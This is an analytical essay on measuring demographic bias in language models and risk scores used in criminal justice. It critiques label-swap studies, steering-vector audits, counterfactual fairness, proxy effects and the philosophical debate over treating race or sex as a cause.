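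The tests are not independent, because they use the same judgments and often the same reference version. LFM 7B, for example, gave shorter sentences to Muslim, Buddhist and Christian defendants than to atheists. All three comparisons use the atheist version, so a few unusually long sentences for atheists could produce all three results.

The effects of sex and ethnicity also seem to be linked. The six models that gave women longer sentences are the same six that gave ethnic minorities shorter ones, and the two effects are often close in size. The coefficients are +0.108 and −0.126 for Gemini Flash 1.5, and +0.104 and −0.110 for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper does not explain the pattern. The models may respond to sex and ethnicity in this way, or some feature of the files may have affected both comparisons.

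Even weak correlation between test results makes a high count less surprising. In 96 independent tests, the number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 2.9. If the average correlation between results were 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 7, and a count of 19 would be 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number instead of 3.2.

The p-values behind the claim of systematic bias are therefore too small, but the claim may still be right. Correlation does not change the average number of false alarms expected, and the models averaged 26 significant labels, far more than the 10 expected by chance. The evidence is strongest for particular labels, such as wealth, whose effect in several models would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 96 tests. The researchers could check the other labels by selecting those that are significant in half the judgments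 and testing them again on the other half.

They also found that more accurate models were more biased. They suggest that models pick up human prejudices as they learn human sentencing patterns. Across the 15 models, a smaller average error went with a larger number of significant labels (p = 0.004). This result depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had the largest error and the fewest significant labels. Without it, the p-value rises to about 0.14.

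The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. A model that answers erratically makes large errors, and its random variation makes the effect of any label harder to detect, so it would have fewer significant labels even if its biases were just as large. The same reasoning could explain why a higher temperature reduced the number of significant labels, and Hu and colleagues themselves warn that randomness may mask bias.

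None of these models was close to usable in court. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, many times the effect of any label in the table.

### Emergency calls to the police

Guey and colleagues tested how 11 models prioritized emergency calls. They wrote 15 calls, five each for religious appearance, gender and race, and made two versions of each. Each model classified every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications across all models. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2.

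The models chose a priority from five levels of an American dispatch scale, from 1 for calls that need no officer to 5 for exceptional dangers. The next table shows how many levels the label changed the priority by on average, regardless of direction.

| Attribute | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

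Most of the effects came from ambiguous calls. Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. In those six, the label moved the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels. The instructions placed such events at level 4, which left little room for the label to change the priority. In the other nine calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag, the average was 0.207 levels. All 34 effects of half a level or more came from these nine.

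Each attribute had two violent calls and three ambiguous ones. The finding that religion mattered most therefore comes largely from comparing three calls for religion with three different calls each for gender and race. Another set of calls might produce a different ranking.

The direction of the effect depended on the story. When a man left a backpack at a subway station and hurried away, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.39 levels in English, with 9 of the 11 models showing an increase. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, similar signs lowered the priority by 0.23 levels. A model that simply associated Muslims with danger would have raised the priority in both stories.

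One call can also account for most of a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average effect for religion, but about 85% of its total came from the monument call, where the Muslim version got a priority 1.7 levels lower in English and 2 levels lower in Mandarin. Without that call, Claude's average across all three attributes would fall from 0.22 to 0.11.

The most striking result for race came from a call in which a woman reported that a man had followed her home. Describing him as Black lowered the priority the models gave the call by 0.22 levels in English. The models may have learned to avoid reacting to race and overcorrected, but Guey and colleagues could not test this. The comparison call gave no race, so describing the man as white might have lowered the priority too.

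A lower priority also has different effects in different calls. At the monument, it makes police less likely to confront a Muslim man who has done nothing wrong, but it delays help for the caller who was followed home. An average across calls mixes these effects, even when it accounts for whether the priority rose or fell.

Gender had a more consistent effect, as models gave female victims higher priority. In a call about being followed at night, changing the victim from a man to a woman raised the priority by 0.27 levels in English and 0.37 in Mandarin, and no model lowered it. In a hostage-taking at a gym, making the attacker a woman had no significant effect.

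#### Five calls are not 150

With five calls per attribute and 30 runs of each call, a model produces 150 comparisons per language. Most of the 30 runs repeated nearly the same test, because they used ten pairs of opening and closing phrases three times each at a temperature of zero, so the 150 comparisons are not independent.

The significance tests treat the runs as independent, so they support conclusions only about these particular calls. Drawing a conclusion about emergency calls in general requires treating each call as one observation. In the five English calls about race, priority changed by about −0.22, −0.03, 0, 0 and +0.12 levels. The average change is −0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.12. The study therefore cannot show whether describing a suspect as Black raises or lowers priority overall, although the effects in two calls were significant.

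### Names in criminal cases

Basu and Chakraborty found much less with ICE-GUARD, a test they built from invented cases. It covers ten fields, including criminal justice, hiring and lending, and swaps names and other signs of ethnicity or sex. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In one criminal case, the name James Smith is changed to Jamal Washington, and the model chooses between a diversion programme, probation and prison.

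Basu and Chakraborty estimated the noise by changing only the punctuation or a single synonym in 300 pairs, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. Demographic swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions on average and at most 4.7% in any field, so no field's rate exceeded the noise. Changing a source's prestige, for instance from a leading bank's analyst to an amateur investor's blog, flipped 5.8% of decisions on average and 22.6% in finance.

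The researchers conclude that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective, but their sample is too small to support this for criminal justice. Although ICE-GUARD contains 3,000 cases, each model read only ten for each field and type of swap. The 3.7% flip rate in criminal justice comes from four changed decisions in about 110 pairs, pooled over all 11 models. Its 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 9.1%, so the true rate could be well above the noise. The study also does not report the direction of the flips, so it cannot show whether they tended to favour one group.

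The figure was higher in the cases based on COMPAS data, where GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 15 of 200 pairs (7.5%, with an interval from 4.6% to 12.0%). That interval includes the 5% baseline, and if the true rate were 5%, a result of 7.5% or more would occur about 8% of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 responded to the demographic details in these cases.

### Dialect and conviction

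In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a test of dialect bias in language models up to GPT-4. They gave each model a short text in either African American English or standard American English and asked for a verdict on the speaker. The prompt gave no other information about the defendant or the crime. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. In a second test, about murder, the models were also more likely to sentence them to death rather than life in prison.

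The experiment found bias that a test with explicit labels could miss, since some of the same models described Black people favourably when the researchers asked about them directly. It provides little information about real trials, where a court has evidence.

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used this task again to test four small models on 500 pairs of sentences: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Saul 7B, which was trained on legal documents. They swapped the dialect, then swapped a stated race ("a Black man" or "a white man"), and also measured the effect of race inside the models.

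The internal test relies on activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes from a text before it answers. It has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model many texts in both dialects. The model's own predictions show how strongly it associates each text with a Black or a white speaker.
2. They use those predictions to weight the activations and find a direction that runs from "white" to "Black". This direction is the steering vector, v.
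3. For each new case, they remove the part of the activations h that already lies along v, then add a chosen amount λ of v:

   h′ = h − (the part of h along v) + λv

4. They raise λ from −1, the white end, to 1, the Black end, and record the conviction rate at each setting. The slope of the line through these rates is the model's sensitivity to race.

The text of the case stayed the same throughout. The researchers then repeated the test with a second steering vector, calculated from texts whose writers presented themselves as members of different racial groups. The table shows the results in percentage points, and positive figures mean more convictions for Black defendants.

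| Model | Dialect swapped | Race stated | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

An auditor who stated the defendant's race would conclude that all four models were biased against white defendants, while one who used steering would conclude that they were biased against Black defendants. The dialect swap had little effect. In three models, the difference was in the opposite direction to Hofmann's result, but it was under two points, small enough to be due to chance with 500 pairs.

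The steering figures give the change for each unit of λ, from the neutral point to one end, so they are not on the same scale as the others. For Saul 7B, the full change from the white end to the Black end would be about 39 points with the first vector and 9 with the second. The two vectors came from different layers of the model, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

#### What steering measures

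Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering reveals biases that ordinary tests miss, and their best evidence comes from loan applications. Stating that an applicant was a woman lowered Llama 3.1's estimated chance of bad credit by only 0.7 points, while steering the model towards "female" lowered it by 5.1 points. The researchers then replaced the stated sex with first names and found a gap of 4.3 points when they used only the most distinctively male and female names. Steering had therefore predicted an effect that names could produce but an explicit label missed.

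The researchers also checked whether steering changed how the model used other information. In the loan test, facts such as credit history had almost the same influence on the answers as before, which makes it less likely that steering had damaged the model's ability to read an application.

In the criminal task, stating the defendant's race produced the opposite result from steering, so the steering result has no comparable confirmation. The models may have a hidden bias against Black defendants and overcorrect when a file mentions race. Or the vector may represent more than race. The researchers calculated it from informal and standard English, so it may partly capture informality, which could affect a verdict regardless of race. The second vector also came from differences in how people write.

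Steering may also create activations that no real case file would produce. A court would want to know how the model responds to ordinary case files, so an auditor who finds high sensitivity inside a model should look for realistic text that has the same effect, as the loan test did with names. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give outside auditors of their commercial models.

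### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Suppose a model adds 3% to every Black defendant's sentence, so that 33 months becomes 34. JudiFair records sentences in months, so it could detect this shift over hundreds of cases, while ICE-GUARD records choices between options such as diversion, probation and prison, and would miss it because both versions of the case lead to prison.

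The ambiguity of the case also affects how much a label swap can change the result. One ICE-GUARD defendant has a clean record and a steady job, and police caught him with two grams of marijuana. Few models would send him to prison under any name. At the other extreme, Hofmann's task requires a verdict with no evidence about the crime. This is useful for revealing a tendency, but it would probably exaggerate the effect of dialect in a case with fingerprints and witnesses. Most sentencing decisions lie somewhere in between, because the law sets a range and leaves the exact term to the judge.

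Differences between models cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ, because some models were tested in more than one study. DeepSeek V3.2 changed only 2 of 100 decisions after demographic swaps in ICE-GUARD, yet it had the largest average effect of the 11 models in the dispatch study. GPT-5.2 also changed 2 of 100 decisions in ICE-GUARD, and in the dispatch study it moved the priority of calls by an average of 0.12 levels. The dispatch calls were more ambiguous and were rated on a finer scale, so an effect was more likely to show.

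Newer models may still be less biased than older ones. JudiFair used models from 2024 and early 2025, while most of those in the dispatch study and ICE-GUARD were newer. But the studies used different cases, so comparing their results does not show whether bias has fallen. Hu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's release date and its number of biased labels, but the release dates spanned only about a year. A fair comparison would test several generations of one developer's models on the same cases.

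Language could account for some of the difference between the effects of sex in JudiFair and ICE-GUARD, since JudiFair's judgments were Chinese and ICE-GUARD's cases were in English. In the dispatch study, the average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the effect of race was about half as large. The effects also sometimes differed in direction, and for gender, the correlation between a model's effects in the two languages was only 0.30.

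The Mandarin calls also had Chinese street names and institutions, so the comparison changed the setting along with the language. An auditor could separate the two by translating the American calls into Mandarin and keeping the American setting. A police force that takes calls in several languages would need to test the model in each one, because a model that treats men and women alike in English may not do so in Mandarin.

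## What a label swap leaves out

At best, a label swap measures how a cue affects one system's output. It cannot measure how group membership shaped the rest of the person's file, such as how often the police had arrested them or which charge the prosecutor chose.

### Direct, total and path-specific effects

Researchers who study cause and effect often draw diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects. A diagram for a simple risk score has four boxes: ethnicity, conduct, recorded arrests and the score. One arrow runs from ethnicity directly to the score, and another runs from ethnicity to recorded arrests, because police may watch some groups more closely. Arrows also run from conduct to recorded arrests and from recorded arrests to the score.

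The direct effect of ethnicity is the change in the score when ethnicity changes and everything else in the file stays the same. The total effect also includes ethnicity's effect on the score through recorded arrests.

Suppose a score adds 2 points for each previous arrest and does not use ethnicity as an input. Heavier policing gives Black residents an average of 1.5 more recorded arrests than white residents with the same conduct. A label swap does not change the arrest count, so the measured effect is zero. The total effect is 2 × 1.5 = 3 points. The direct effect is zero, but an agency would be wrong to present that as proof that ethnicity makes no difference to people's scores.

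A path-specific effect covers only the routes the auditor chooses. Suppose the score also added 1 point for having no fixed address, and housing discrimination raised the share of Black residents without one from 20% to 40%. The total effect would then be 3.2 points, with 3 through arrests and 0.2 through housing. An auditor concerned only with policing would report the 3 points.

Choosing which routes to include involves a moral judgement. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted a smaller share of women than of men, but the gap disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department. Women had applied to more competitive departments. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider such a gap acceptable if applicants chose their departments freely. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from certain subjects might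 disagree. A similar disagreement could arise in criminal justice if one group faces more drug charges. An auditor who accepts the charge as a fair reason for a longer sentence would leave out the route through the charge, while one who suspects that police searched the group more often would include it.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues also propose a definition of fairness that covers every route. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, after allowing for everything else in the file that would have been different too. In symbols:

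P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The equation must hold for every prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, X is the rest of the file, Ŷ is the prediction, and U is the background factors that nothing in the file causes. A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′. Both sides describe the same person, who actually has attribute a and file x.

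Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact depends on its causes. Take a Black man with four recorded arrests, who scores 8 under the 2-point formula. Suppose heavier policing has added one arrest to the records of half of Black residents and two to those of the other half. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Infer the background factors.** The auditor works out how many arrests the man's conduct would have led to under ordinary policing. The answer is three or two, and in this example both are equally likely.
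2. **Change the attribute.** The auditor sets his ethnicity to white in the equations.
3. **Recompute what follows from it.** The extra arrests disappear, which leaves three or two, so his score would have been 6 or 4.

His real score is 8 and his counterfactual score averages 5, so the formula is not counterfactually fair to him. The 3-point difference matches the total effect.

A label swap changes only the protected attribute. The man in the swapped file is white but still has four arrests, including the one or two that came from the policing of Black neighbourhoods.

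A system can also be counterfactually fair and fail a label swap. The amended score in Daniel's town, which subtracts one arrest for Black defendants, is an example if heavier policing added exactly one arrest to every Black defendant's record. Kusner and colleagues show the same pattern in an invented car insurance case. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges them.

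In a linear version of this example, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate is γU. An insurer that fits a formula to both car colour and race gets:

prediction = (γ/β) × (X − αA) = γU

Subtracting αA removes the effect of race on colour preference, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. A label swap would show that race affects the price, because it changes A but not the car.

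### What the data cannot confirm

An auditor rarely knows the right causal equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally cannot be proven false, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

Suppose half of a town's white residents have no arrests and half have two, while half of its Black residents have two and half have four. Heavier policing may have added two arrests to every Black resident's record. Or it may have added four arrests for Black residents who would otherwise have had none, and nothing for those who would otherwise have had two. Both explanations fit the figures and give an average effect of two arrests.

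The two explanations have different implications for individuals. A Black man with two arrests would have had none if he were white under the first explanation, but still two under the second. The second seems less plausible, but no data can rule it out because nobody can observe the same man's record both as a Black man and as a white man. An auditor therefore needs stronger assumptions to estimate the effect on one defendant than to estimate the average effect.

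The safest approach is to predict only from facts that the attribute cannot affect. Kusner and colleagues note that many problems offer few or no such facts. In their main example, predicting first-year law school grades, they thought race and sex could affect every available score, so they had to assume an unseen quality called knowledge, unrelated to race or sex, and infer it from the scores.

### Who gets into the files

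Selection is another problem because case files cover only people whom police stopped or prosecutors charged. In a hypothetical town, police arrest everyone they find with an illegal weapon.

| | White residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carrying a weapon | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped, with a weapon | 40 | 40 |
| Stopped, without a weapon | 40 | 160 |
| Share of stops that lead to arrest | 50% | 20% |

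Police stopped 18% of the Black residents who had no weapon and only 4% of the white ones. An auditor with only the stop records might conclude that police are more lenient towards Black people, since fewer of their stops lead to arrest. No label swap on those records could reveal the difference in stop rates, because they include only people who were stopped. Removing ethnicity from the files has the same limit. The software that Walia and colleagues built for race-blind charging can hide a suspect's race from a prosecutor, but it cannot change whom the police arrested.

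Kusner and colleagues encountered a selection problem when they applied their method to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. In their model, arrests depend on race and an unobserved factor called criminality, which they assume is independent of race. They estimate that arrests would have fallen from 5,659 to 3,722 if every man had been white, and risen to 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic.

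If police stopped minority men on weaker grounds, as in the invented town, the minority men in the data would have lower average criminality than the white men. The assumption that criminality is independent of race would then be false, and the model would understate how much race raised a stopped man's chance of arrest. The estimates also fit the data poorly. Under that assumption, making every man white should give the white men's arrest rate of 12.1%, or about 4,700 arrests. Kusner and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

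*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that most causal fairness methods assume that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, they would on average have resembled the people now in it. This assumption is justified in a randomised medical trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Sex is also close to random at birth, but law school applicants are not a random sample of the population. In the 1950s, many of the men who applied would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

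Data can sometimes disprove the assumption but can never confirm it. Fawkes and colleagues tested it on a popular dataset that includes everyone in the US census who meets fixed rules, such as earning more than $100 a year. If the assumption held, no woman could have had more than about a 48% chance of being included, whatever her circumstances. But any woman who met the rules was certain to be included, so the assumption is false for this dataset.

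When this assumption fails, a predictor built with these methods is guaranteed only to give each group the same distribution of predictions. The usual estimates of path-specific effects rely on the same assumption. Fawkes and colleagues left race out of their formal analysis because race is correlated, even at birth, with family education, wealth and neighbourhood.

They also describe a case where changing only the label is correct. Suppose we want to know whether a woman would have received the same decision if she had been a man at the moment she applied. Her grades came earlier, so they should stay the same. By the same reasoning, a label swap suits an auditor who wants to know how a sentencing model treats a defendant once the file is complete.

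### A model of court records

Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city to predict which of 20 events will occur at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea, a jail sentence or release without paying bail. The model's inputs include the defendant's race, sex and age, the charges, any previous cases and the court clerk's notes. Rosen and Culotta changed one input at a time, held the others fixed and measured the average shift in the predicted probabilities.

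| Input changed | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Number of previous cases | 0.32 |
| Age | 0.17 |
| Race | 0.09 |

The model gave Black defendants a higher chance of being appointed a public defender and of a finding of probable cause, meaning enough evidence for the case to continue. But these shifts were smaller than those for a defendant's previous cases. Rosen and Culotta conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant facts than on demographics.

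Another of their tests supports this as a description of the model. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses events or predicts events that do not happen. Leaving out race, sex and age lowered F1 from 0.572 to 0.568, less than the usual variation between test runs. Leaving out the clerk's notes lowered it to 0.534. A race label adds little to the model's predictions when the rest of the record is available.

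The swap holds previous cases, charges, bail and the clerk's notes fixed, although race may have influenced all of them, so it does not show that race has little effect on what happens to defendants. If heavier policing gives Black defendants more previous cases, some of the 0.32-point shift attributed to case history is part of the total effect of race.

The ranking also depends on the size of each change. Going from no previous cases to ten is a bigger step than going from none to one, and neither step has an equivalent for race. A substantial shift in one event could also barely change the averages, because they cover 20 possible events, fewer than two of which occurred at a typical hearing.

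Rosen and Culotta describe their test as a practical stand-in for counterfactual fairness that needs no causal model. It is better understood as a test of the label's direct effect, because it leaves the rest of the file unchanged. They also warn that it does not show that the model performs equally well across groups, since they did not compare its errors by race, age or sex. The model learned from this court's records, so it describes patterns in past decisions and cannot show what caused a judge's decision.

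### Finding proxies

If a system never receives ethnicity, an auditor has no label to swap and has to look for proxies among the inputs. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear test in American law for how strong a proxy may be, and suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps.

For a score that adds up points, the auditor can calculate how much each input contributes to the average gap between groups:

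contribution = points per unit × difference between the groups' averages

Recorded arrests contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 points in the earlier example. An input that differs greatly between groups contributes nothing if the score gives it no weight.

The auditor should also train a separate model to predict ethnicity from all the inputs together, because several weak clues combined can predict it more accurately than any one of them. If three unrelated facts each point to the right one of two groups 70% of the time, choosing the group that at least two of them point to is right 78% of the time. This test is most useful for complex models, which can combine inputs in ways that checking each input separately would miss.

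Neither test shows that a proxy is unfair, because the proxy may also predict reoffending well within every group. The auditor can separate these two roles by training the score with and without ethnicity and comparing the weights.

### Proxy effects in pretrial prediction

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use this comparison to study predictions of who will miss court. They also surveyed eight tools used in policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and found that none used race but all used information about past crime.

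They explain the problem with 100 imaginary defendants. Forty of the 50 Black defendants have a criminal record, as do 15 of the 50 white defendants. Fitting two formulas to the same data gives these predictions of the chance of missing court:

with race: 3.8% + 54.1 points for a record + 33.0 points if Black

without race: 11.1% + 70.7 points for a record

Leaving race out raises the weight on a criminal record by 16.6 points, because having a record then partly stands in for being Black. Yang and Dobbie call this the proxy effect. Among people with a record, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of those without one. The difference is 50.5 percentage points, and 0.505 × 33.0 is about 16.6, allowing for rounding.

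Their solution is to include race when calculating the weights, then give everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. The table shows the average predicted risk under each approach.

| | White | Black | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race used throughout | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% | 35 |
| Race used only to calculate the weights | 37% | 64% | 27 |

Changing a defendant's race would not change the prediction under either of the last two approaches, so auditors could not tell them apart with a label swap. The Dutch probation service treated migration background in OxRec similarly. Yang and Dobbie's analysis suggests that retraining OxRec without that input could create proxy effects that the existing weights avoid.

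Their solution leaves a gap of 27 points because more of the Black defendants have a record. Yang and Dobbie do not consider this gap unwarranted, but they acknowledge that biased policing may have contributed to the records and say they know of no systematic way to correct for it. Their proxy effect therefore covers only part of the effect that runs through recorded arrests. In the earlier example, their method might change the 2 points per arrest, but it would not remove the 1.5 extra arrests.

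They then applied the comparison to 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men released before trial. Every input they tested was correlated with race. Leaving out race changed the inputs' weights, mostly by small amounts. Without race, being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.6. A drink-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, the largest change for any input.

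The published weights and group averages imply that these proxy effects were modest. With the corrected weights, the average predicted risk was about 2 points higher for Black men than for white men. Leaving out race widened the gap by roughly a third of a point. Earlier failures to appear contributed most to the gap. They averaged 1.89 for Black men and 0.86 for white men, and each one raised predicted risk by 2.4 points, so together they added about 2.5 points to the gap, which other inputs partly offset.

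Yang and Dobbie nevertheless report that their methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. A small change in predicted risk could do this if many defendants are near the cut-off for detention.

Yang and Dobbie modelled their formula on the Public Safety Assessment but had to use somewhat different inputs. Two of theirs, drink-driving charges and average income in the county of arrest, are not in the real tool, so its proxy effects may differ. Selection also affects the results, as in any study of bail scores, because about 15% of otherwise eligible defendants stayed in jail until trial. Weights calculated from the released men could be wrong for those who were detained.

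## Whether ethnicity, sex or class can be treated as a cause

When a changed label changes a sentence, the usual argument that the system discriminates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Discrimination is worse treatment because of an attribute, such as race or religion.
2. "Because of" means that the treatment would have been different if the attribute, and nothing else, had been different.
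3. A matched test changes the attribute and nothing else.
4. So if matched cases get different treatment, the attribute caused the difference, and the system discriminates.

The second premise is familiar in American law and common in social science. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's version from the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) cites a 2004 report in which the National Research Council told researchers to ask what would have happened to a nonwhite person if that person had been white.

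Suppose a language model sentences burglars to an average of 14 months when the file includes "He is Christian" and 16 months when it includes "He is Muslim", and the auditor has ruled out chance and general sensitivity to wording. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on one case as the difference between its outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it, which here is 16 − 14 = 2 months. Researchers studying people can see only one of the two outcomes for each person, but an auditor can see both by running both versions of the file through the model. It is harder to say what the treatment was.

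### Causes that nobody can change

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. The slogan for this view is "no causation without manipulation".

Kohler-Hausmann finds two difficulties in treating race as a cause. Nobody can assign a race to an adult, and a person's race precedes almost everything else about them. Her example is the comedian Eddie Murphy, who wore white make-up in a 1984 television sketch to see how New York treated a white man. If Murphy had been white from birth, his education, speech and humour might have been different. A researcher who held those facts fixed would remove part of the effect of race.

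The practical impossibility of changing someone's race is a weak objection to treating race as a cause. Researchers could not ethically force people to smoke, but it is clear what such an experiment would involve. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could distinguish an effect of race from an association. Weinberger adds that imagining a change of race at birth would answer the wrong question. A woman who was refused a job last week is not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race.

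#### Perception as the cause

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around both difficulties. They treat the decision-maker as the unit of study and the perception of race as the cause. The experiment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Researchers can hold fixed whatever was settled before that moment, but anything later might be an effect of the perception.

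How ethnicity is treated as a cause affects which facts an analysis should adjust for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected the outcome of a stop. The judge found the analysis unsatisfactory, partly because it left out facts such as how drivers behaved towards the police. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for that behaviour could hide discrimination, because a driver may be reacting to how the officer has already treated him.

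The approach suits a language model well because the model is the decision-maker, the word "Muslim" is the treatment, and the defendant's record was complete before the model read the file. The two months are the effect of telling the model that the defendant is Muslim. But Greiner and Rubin assume that how a decision-maker learns someone's race does not affect the decision. Tonneau and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for language models, because different cues for the same race often shifted a model's advice in opposite directions.

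Weinberger objects that perceived race cannot replace race everywhere in a causal diagram. A job applicant may have weaker qualifications because of earlier discrimination, but this employer's perception of the applicant's race did not cause them. Similarly, a sentencing model's response to the word "Muslim" cannot explain why the police arrested the defendant four times. An auditor who wants to measure the total effect of religion still has to include religion itself in the diagram.

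Another problem is whether discrimination can be based on a mistake about someone's group. If a clerk wrongly records a Christian defendant as Muslim, the defendant also gets the extra two months. Weinberger describes a view on which a person must belong to the group to suffer discrimination on that ground, and admits that this may be controversial. Britain's Equality Act, by contrast, protects people whom others wrongly believe to have a protected characteristic.

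#### Race as a bundle

In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested treating race as a "bundle of sticks". Nobody can change the whole bundle, but an experimenter can change some of the sticks, such as a name or a dialect. For a Muslim defendant, the bundle might include belief, prayer, dress, a name and ties to a mosque. An auditor who follows this approach reports the effect of each cue separately and does not claim to have measured the effect of the whole attribute.

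Weinberger thinks the metaphor leaves out why experimenters choose their cues. When Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their invented résumés, they rejected some that were common among Black Americans, such as Maurice and Jerome, because survey respondents did not recognise them as Black names. They needed names that would convey race to an employer. Weinberger concludes that a name is better understood as a proxy for race than as a part of it.

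### Categories made of social facts

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can work around the practical problem of manipulation, but she objects to the third premise, that a matched test changes only race. As a social constructivist about race, she thinks that slavery, colonisation, segregation and similar practices created racial categories, and that skin colour marks membership only because of this history. If race consists of social relations and meanings, nobody can remove it from a person and leave the rest unchanged, so "the same person, but white" has no definite meaning.

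She illustrates this with an imaginary island ruled by Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Other islanders step off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could give an islander a cape and stick and watch people step aside. They would do so because they took the wearer for a Royal, not simply because of the cape, and the anthropologist would have to know the island's ranks to understand this.

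Kohler-Hausmann calls this a constitutive explanation, which explains what something does by what it consists of. A wine glass breaks because a spoon hits it, but also because it is fragile, and its fragility consists in its molecular structure. When a driver says "I didn't get a ticket because I'm white", Kohler-Hausmann takes this as a statement about what being white consists of in America, including being presumed not to be a criminal.

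She also argues that showing a causal effect is not enough to establish discrimination. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an act, as "cowardly" does. A model that gave people longer sentences for having freckles would be irrational, but few people would see this as the same wrong as giving them longer sentences for being Black. Explaining the difference requires an account of how the category works in society and a moral view of how its members should be treated.

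This matters in selective prosecution cases, where *Armstrong* requires defendants to identify similar people of another race. Kohler-Hausmann discusses stings in which American agents recruit people to rob a fictitious drug stash. In one New York case, none of the 95 defendants in 18 such stings was white. The judge would not even order the government to disclose more evidence, partly because the defendants had not identified a white person who told an informant about robbing drug dealers and was not targeted. The judge also noted that other conspirators, not informants, had recruited 76 of the 95.

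Kohler-Hausmann, who wrote an expert report in that case, argues that the demand for similarity has no natural limit. Agents can usually point to a criminal record or a home in a high-crime area, which are more common in some groups partly because of racial inequality. Whoever decides which facts must match is therefore deciding what counts as fair.

An auditor can accept her objection and still treat the two extra months that the model gives Muslims as evidence of discrimination. She says matched tests can provide such evidence because most people believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. The auditor can add the corresponding premise that being Muslim is no reason for a longer sentence, which few people would dispute.

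The objection is stronger when a test finds no difference. Suppose the model gives 14 months to both defendants, who each have three previous arrests. If police stop Muslims more often for the same conduct, someone could argue that three arrests are weaker evidence of the Muslim defendant's behaviour and that he should get a shorter sentence. The auditor would need a moral argument as well as the test result to call the model fair.

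#### The case of sex

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised a similar objection to the use of sex in causal diagrams. Mossé and colleagues explain that such diagrams require modularity, meaning that an experimenter could in principle change each variable without automatically changing another. "Red" and "crimson" cannot both be variables in one diagram, because nobody can turn a crimson ball blue and keep it crimson. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex cannot be separated from many of its supposed effects either, because social norms about those effects are part of what sex is.

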